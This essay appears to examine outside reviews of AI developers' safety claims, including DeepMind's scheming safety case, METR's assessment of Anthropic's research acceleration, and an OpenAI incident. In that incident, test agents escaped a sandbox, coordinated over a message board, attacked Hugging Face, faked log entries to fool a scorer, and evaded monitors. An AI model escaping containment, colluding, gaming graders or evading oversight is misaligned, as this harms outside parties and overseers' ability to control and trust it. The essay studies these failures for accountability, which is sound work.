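Which figure matters depends on whether the user can recognise a successful attempt and discard the failures. Someone attacking a piece of software can practise on a private copy and see at once when an exploit works, so the ten-try figure better reflects the danger. A novice with ten different answers to a laboratory problem may not know which is right. At one time, Anthropic planned to count a task as passed if a model solved it once in ten tries, because it reasoned that a 10% success rate would probably be easy to raise. By 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, both Anthropic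 and OpenAI allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks.

His main complaint was that companies seldom explained why their results meant that a model was safe, which better elicitation would not have fixed. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew that they could not already do so. When reporting on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered one biology test valid for ruling out danger, but it left this caveat out when it reported on the Claude 4 models. If a company never states what score would change its mind, a reviewer has little to compare the result with, and nobody can later establish that the company's judgement was wrong.

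Project Zero corrected Meta by publishing a better result. Nobody seems to have formally reviewed the error, so outsiders don't know why Meta's testers trusted the 5% result or whether they changed their methods afterwards. Stein-Perlman notes that no mechanism held companies accountable for running their tests well or interpreting the results correctly.

### Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

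In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. It claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm in this way, and it has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
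2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Google DeepMind supported premise 2 with the model's results on proxy tasks, so its tests could have had the same elicitation problems as Meta's. Premise 1 rests on published literature and on reasoning about threats. If premise 1 is false, low scores on the proxy tasks prove little, however hard the testers tried to elicit better ones.

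*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by a team of six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They therefore spent most of the review looking for doubts. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, built its own model of the system, and brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm, developing four of them in detail. Some members looked for counter-examples to the premises while others weighed the evidence.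 Finally, the team drew up the three most promising "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the original case.

For the logic check, two people each took one branch of the argument and then criticized each other's work. This is a sensible precaution, because the two reviewers flagged few of the same fallacies in the air-traffic safety case that Greenwell and colleagues studied. Two members weighed the evidence using confirmation theory, a formal account of how strongly evidence supports a claim. They found that this helped them look at the evidence from different angles, but they could not use the results directly.

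The safety case left out much of what the reviewers needed. They could not tell whether the "AI model" in the claim meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean some of Google DeepMind's staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. It did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They were also unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. A post-mortem would have to settle this early, because if no one relied on the case, its flaws cannot explain a bad decision.

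The reviewers also found no justification for how long the safety case would remain valid. In its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, any models developed before the next regular test will stay below the corresponding danger level. The reviewers objected that situational awareness, and some of the abilities that underlie stealth, make an AI product more useful, so Google DeepMind is working to increase abilities whose absence its safety case depends on. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

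Their most substantial criticism was of premise 1. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls into a system where it could do great damage.

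The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were accidents, so they do not show how a model that intended harm would get a bad change past its overseers. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, though CrowdStrike's was well above it. Still, the two cases show that ordinary oversight of human staff does not reliably prevent severe harm. Google DeepMind had assumed that it does when arguing that a model would need exceptional stealth. A saboteur who needs only one change to go through has to hide much less than one who must stay hidden for months. Some of the team's own harm scenarios also need no scheming, such as staff relying on AI so heavily that safety systems decay and a later model exploits the weakness.

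The review weakens the argument without showing that the conclusion was false. None of the steps the team lists involved retesting Gemini. Strong results from later Gemini models would not refute the claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They would show that the claim could not be extended to those models, but the safety case has no rule for deciding when that has happened. To overturn the original judgement on premise 2, someone would have to get better results from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, as Project Zero did with GPT-4 Turbo. Google DeepMind has made this possible by publishing its tests, and the reviewers praised it for that and for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

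### Anthropic's February claim about automated research

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public material, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

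Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the results showed little about overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had framed the questions badly. In its summary of the survey, Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR had found in earlier research that it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Sample size matters because, to use invented numbers, if 15 randomly chosen employees all answered no to a question, the share of all employees who would answer yes could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level.

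METR also objected to the structure of the argument. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also add to the danger. This objection matters more than the miscounted answer, because a larger and better survey about full automation would still not measure the speed-up that could come before it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The evaluations are stronger evidence than the lack of public reports, since a company could automate much of its own research without announcing it.

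METR published two versions of this review, one based on the report it originally received and the other accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR found the support inadequate in both. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress. The private version of Anthropic's next report included at least one such leading indicator, though Anthropic may have planned this anyway.

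### How close to a factor of two

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the report, notes that by August Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had "saturated", meaning the models scored so near the top that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but, according to the commentary, with noticeably less conviction than before.

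METR's testers had similar trouble measuring models' ability to do AI R&D. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that this ability was growing fast in public models and becoming harder to measure.

Because fewer tests were informative, estimates of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research became more important. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems, and that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

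The version METR saw was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private text gave a central estimate just below two, described as more likely to be too high than too low, but also described a true figure above two as "plausible". From figures in the same text, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

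Anthropic's public wording accurately summarized its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and that the company thought the real figure might be higher. A reader would reasonably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that some distance remained, but the indicator METR examined was only 1.5% short, a smaller gap than anyone can reliably measure in a research speed-up.

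In November METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come well before a catastrophe. A company that passes the threshold without noticing loses time to prepare.

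Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a stronger claim about the July models than METR had. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself. Based on METR's findings and Anthropic's safety policy, it looked to her as if Anthropic had already passed the threshold, which she called "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had also updated the threshold between its February and August reports, so anyone comparing them has to check which version each one uses.

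### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based this judgement on much better access than any of the other reviewers had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The investigation took a little over six person-months, compared with about four for the review of Google DeepMind's safety case, and the difference in access between the two teams was far greater.

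Most of those who worked on METR's assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its investigators looked at internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model.

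This is a different quantity from the one in the August report. Anthropic had estimated how much faster its research went with AI than it would have gone without it. METR's main figure compares the recent pace of improvement with an earlier pace, whatever caused the change. It comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks:

| Estimate | Result |
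|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier period | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same comparison with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI (METR's guess) | about 80% |

On the simplest reading of the last row, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called the 80% substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

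The range under other analyses casts more doubt on the result than the confidence interval does, because at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or its earlier figures may have been too low. If Anthropic's testers had failed to draw out the older models' full abilities, part of the later rise would come from better measurement. Underestimating a model can therefore also lead people to overestimate how quickly its successors are improving.

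Nobody outside the company could have made this assessment well from public information. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that this pattern doesn't hold when the unreleased models are included. Outside forecasts were also too low. He notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

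### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

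So readers can examine the calculation from benchmark scores, but they cannot see what METR gave more weight to. For example, the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be the assessment's most important finding for forecasting the next year, but outsiders cannot check it.

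Mowshowitz infers that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Since these researchers had seen all the evidence and were still unsure what it meant, it would be worth having more experts review it.

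On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted METR safety report. The letter gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the last day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she broadly accepted METR's conclusions and called its findings serious, but refused to provide the full report or the omitted information. She did not explain each redaction, saying only that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called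 this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

Byrne replied the same day in a second letter under the same heading (Byrne 2026). He acknowledged the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print but argued that it did not justify refusing a parliamentary committee a confidential copy. He has a point, since Anthropic says it is worried about competitors and the committee is not one. The copy could still leak, and the committee would probably need technical help to judge evidence that METR's own staff found ambiguous. Byrne asked for the copy by 11 December.

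## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Two METR researchers helped investigate an incident at OpenAI two months before METR finished its assessment of Anthropic. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Without being told to, about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' records, and on 26 August the outsiders and the company each published a report.

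### What the agents did and who noticed

Each agent was a copy of a model that used software tools to work through a task on its own. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work because it wanted to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

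Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and ended up attacking Hugging Face. The agents noticed one another through a shared service for installing software and began using it as a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags they had to submit without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their records and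 reject any flag they had not earned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags immediately and received full marks.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier signs:

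| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems picked up | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
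| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the service, found after their activity had crashed it | Rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the service's credentials | Began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June is the most awkward of these for OpenAI. OpenAI explains that the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, but its own responders had recognized it as a message board eight days earlier. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but its blog post of the same day used "should have", which, unlike the report's wording, admits a fault.

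Outsiders had also given warnings. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which Wijk and colleagues cite, had found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. On 26 June METR (2026) published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that OpenAI had itself reported cases of the model trying to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR nonetheless took some comfort from OpenAI's candour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes the view that the reports of cheating were "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment".

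METR had been reassured by monitoring of the models' internal deployment, but the incident arose from tests. OpenAI later disclosed that its monitors for reading models' reasoning had not been running on those tests. The agents first took administrator control of the software service on the day METR published. Anthropic had made a similar mistake about its contractors' traffic.

### Which claim had failed

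OpenAI published a safety argument during the incident. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the new models' tests and safeguards, is dated 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It rates the models' cyber ability as "High" but below "Critical", the top level in the company's safety framework. A model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote that in its testing the GPT-5.6 models "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". GPT-5.6 Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used software and found promising ones, but never produced a complete working attack.

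Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that, after the incident, AI safety experts said OpenAI's models now had critical cyber ability. OpenAI conceded in its report that autonomous agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments".

This does not quite refute the system card, which covers the three GPT-5.6 models and not the research model that drove the attack. One GPT-5.6 agent did run code on a Hugging Face server, but it was repeating a method another agent had already used. OpenAI's framework also defines Critical by what a model can do, whereas here hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries over several days. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The claim may therefore still be true of GPT-5.6 Sol working alone, but anyone who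 used the card to judge what OpenAI's models could do that month would have been badly wrong.

OpenAI's claim that the test environment would contain its models plainly failed. The company could justify running capable models without safeguards only if they could not reach anything real. It says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, the sealed-off computer system in which the agents worked. The agents got out by finding flaws that nobody had known about, and testers can fairly say they could not have foreseen this. They had less excuse after 26 May, when an internal team saw agents on the internet, and less still after 5 July. For six weeks before the attack, part of the company had evidence that the sandbox did not contain the agents. The system card's section on security controls describes how OpenAI stops outsiders from stealing data and models, which is a different danger from a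 model breaking out.

The card reports ExploitGym results and states that an AI judge confirms that each solution used the intended flaw, but Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's set-up in July had no such judge. These may have been different runs, since the card lists 869 tasks and OpenAI's August report lists 898. If they were the same runs, the published scores could include cheating. Neither August report explains the difference. The rating would stand either way, because OpenAI did not use ExploitGym to decide whether the models were below Critical.

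### The terms of the investigation

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes industry pressure on OpenAI to explain the incident, and OpenAI's promise of a review with external advisers and oversight from a board committee. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details for others to study. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and a day later it had an agreement with OpenAI.

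The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who was on contract to METR. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, or about 18 person-days on site. METR's later work at Anthropic took more than six person-months. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free in their analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves.

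The two sides agreed on seven questions. In short, they were:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. That period runs from the first time agents took administrator control of the software service to the last significant attack on Hugging Face. It is a sensible period for studying the attack, but it leaves out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the internal sighting of 26 May, and the agents' later takeover of a cluster of OpenAI's own computers, which OpenAI discovered on 19 July.

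The alert of 27 June falls within the period under review, but the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. This put almost everything that OpenAI's staff did or failed to do outside the review's scope. Wijk and colleagues therefore reviewed an incident but not a claim, in the sense used for the other cases here. They could find out how the agents got to Hugging Face, but not why anybody had thought it safe to restart the tests on 7 July.

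OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, but it used this power fairly lightly. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, which paraphrases others. Wijk and colleagues state at the top that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR could not have written this about its Anthropic assessment, which was heavily redacted, although Anthropic had allowed a broader inquiry than OpenAI did.

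That statement covers only missing information. OpenAI also commented on drafts in several rounds, and the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. Readers can't tell how much the emphasis changed.

### How fuller data changed the picture

The agreement was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI twice invited the team back, and each time the investigators substantially rewrote their report:

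| Visit | Agents' records available | Share of relevant activity covered | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Main kinds of message identified, but not how sophisticated the teamwork was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | Most messages traced to their authors, projects reconstructed, altered records discovered |

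OpenAI had picked the early records by searching for signs of the break-in, which suited finding the attack but was a poor way to learn what else the agents were doing. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an author in the records. With so few messages, the true share that could be matched could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and matched a quarter of them, which confirmed that the investigators were missing most of the activity.

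OpenAI's conduct here counts in its favour, though it took some persuading. On 3 August the investigators had asked for broader data, and offered to continue without it if they could publish a description of the gap. OpenAI initially chose to have them continue without it, because collecting everything would take much longer. It provided the data after reading a draft warning that the team might be missing important events. The investigators seem to have obtained data they had no power to demand because they had the right to publish the limitations of their work.

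On the last visit, the team matched 93 of 100 random messages to the exact moment they were written, and six more to a likely author. It could now follow the agents from message to message. One agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. They often noted that it was wrong or outside their task. The investigators also looked for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

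The altered records were discovered only at this stage. Some agents had learned to make false commands or results appear in their own logs to try to fool the scorer. At least 96 of the 1,300 records contained such fakes. All those found were small and obvious tests, but an earlier search for deception had missed them, and a better fake would be harder to spot. Investigators of such incidents therefore have to check whether the agents altered the records.

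The dates OpenAI had set made this problem worse. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by the 19th agents had regained administrator control of the service that held it, so they could have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, but they could not check because they had no agents' records from after 13 July. The completeness check also began with messages from the main board, so it could not reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. Other searches suggested that these other channels carried a small minority of the traffic.

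### One of the suspects as analyst

Three people could not read 1,300 records in six days, because many were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word). They gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and its human supervisors could read only a sample.

The team caught Sol making serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and another time it described nonexistent differences between two sets of records. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding label, but Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team had a second copy of Sol review the episode, it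 suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, because the agent had approval from other agents on the board.

The investigators acknowledge that they were not protected against deliberate deception by their analyst, Sol. They saw no sign of it but doubted they would have noticed. Reading hundreds of records of agents helping one another might also have encouraged Sol to do the same.

Sol was much more dependable where the team could check the answer. It helped build a method for estimating when each action happened, and when the team tested the method on actions whose times were known but hidden from it, half of its estimates were within about 12 seconds. Nobody can check against known answers whether an agent meant to mislead a human, and this is where a sympathetic analyst does the most damage. The finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people is therefore less well supported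 than the account of what they did and when. A model from another company would have had less reason to be lenient, but using one would have required OpenAI to send its raw records to a competitor.

The investigators also had no access to the research model that was mainly responsible for the incident. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution for a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that the investigators could only read what the model had done. They could not run it again to see what it would do if, for example, the target were a hospital.

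### OpenAI's own report

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation. Their report and OpenAI's agree on the main events but are hard to reconcile on two points.

The first difference is motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer, since many already had their flags or were sure that no legitimate solution existed. OpenAI's blog post comes closer to this finding, explaining that agents kept going for days after finding the right flag. The difference affects the remedy, because securing the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, whereas telling the agents how OpenAI would score them might have.

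The two accounts also differ on the logs. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The outside team found 96 records with faked entries and thought a grader would have used these records. OpenAI may have meant that no agent had rewritten an earlier entry, and the outside team found no such rewriting either. Neither side was responsible for resolving the difference, but readers need to know whether the logs are reliable because monitoring is central to OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident.

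OpenAI's report covers much that the outsiders could not examine. The company searched millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the research model. In one case an agent broke into the place that held the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the program, and earned a reward for it. More serious kinds of unauthorized messaging also became more common as training went on. OpenAI believes this resulted from training in which it had rewarded agents for working together. That explanation is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but it rests on the company's interpretation of data that nobody outside it has seen.

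OpenAI also argues that its present defences would have worked. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI gives to customers. The company also wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this prediction already knowing the outcome. While studying the incident, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, and it does not say whether the system now in use benefited. If it did, catching this incident would be weaker evidence that the system would catch the next one.

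Even a perfect alert would have solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI had an alert on 27 June and its staff understood roughly what was happening but let the test continue. The more relevant fix is a new rule that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### What a full inquiry would have asked

METR's proposal of 28 July gives a standard for judging the agreement signed the next day. Six of the seven agreed questions have close counterparts in it. Wijk and colleagues list three topics from the proposal that their investigation did not cover:

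| Topic in METR's proposal | Outside investigation | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did and why | Covered, for 26 June to 13 July | Covered, from April to 20 July |
| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Excluded | Partly covered, with earlier episodes in training |
| Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Excluded | Not directly answered |
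| How the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it | Excluded | Covered, from OpenAI's own data |

The third topic matters most for judging future risk, and it is the only one that nobody could study without running the research model. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so a later inquiry could still run it. The second topic has since become more pressing because Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that other models had acted on real systems during tests.

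METR's proposal covers how agents behave. An inquiry into the failed claim would also need to ask who approved running these models without safeguards, what evidence they had that the sandbox would hold, who heard about the 26 May sighting, and who decided to restart the tests. The answers are in emails, test reports and the memories of staff, none of which the outside team had permission to pursue.

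### Whether a voluntary review can be tough

OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates, excluded questions about its own conduct and had the final say on non-public material. Under such terms, a company can share plenty of evidence about its models while shielding its managers from scrutiny. The investigators also had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because METR cannot do its work unless companies give it access.

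Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They think OpenAI set a strong precedent by bringing in outsiders during its own investigation and giving them more than a thousand unredacted records.

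The investigators have a good argument for accepting the terms. Nobody could have forced OpenAI to give them access, and without their visits the public would have had only the company's simpler account of stolen answers, which left out 96 altered records. This is a weaker justification for the narrow scope. If harsh findings deter companies from volunteering, voluntary reviews will be mild or rare, and they are likely to be weakest on the questions that embarrass the company most. Investigators with legal powers, such as accident boards in other industries, don't depend on companies inviting them back.

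A practical compromise would be to put the scope of an outside investigation in writing before an incident. OpenAI and METR negotiated theirs eight days after the disclosure, when OpenAI already knew roughly what it would rather not have examined. With a standing agreement, they would have had to decide whether to cover the conduct of staff as well as models before anyone knew whom excluding staff would protect.

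### The dismissals and the promised fixes

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

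An outsider can't tell from this who is right. A company is entitled to protect secrets even from a reviewer it has invited, but it could also use the same rules to punish candour. The effect on later reviews may be the same either way. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data and what else existed. Staff who think a careless remark to METR could get them fired will volunteer less. A future agreement could reduce this risk by stating what employees may tell the investigators and promising that nobody will be punished for it.

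By the time OpenAI published its August report, it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. It was also moving risky tests into more isolated systems. It now required the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored in all training and tests that used tools.

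Outsiders have since checked one of these promises. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published on 22 October, describes three weeks of tests by two researchers with deep access, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They studied the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when their testing began. OpenAI replied that it now monitors every such run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In August it had named an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two statements do not make clear whether it still monitors all models between the two.

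The public's only evidence for the other fixes, including the isolated systems and the 30-minute rule, is OpenAI's own account. In August the company was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs, and it gave no date for finishing. In that review, OpenAI would have to explain why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

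## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute review their own testing incidents

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its test agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar incidents. It reported three on 30 July. Six weeks later it reported a fourth and withdrew part of its explanation for the others. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had caught one of Anthropic's models attacking real people during an AISI test. Both organizations investigated themselves before inviting METR to review the events.

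### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. The incidents affected three outside organizations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

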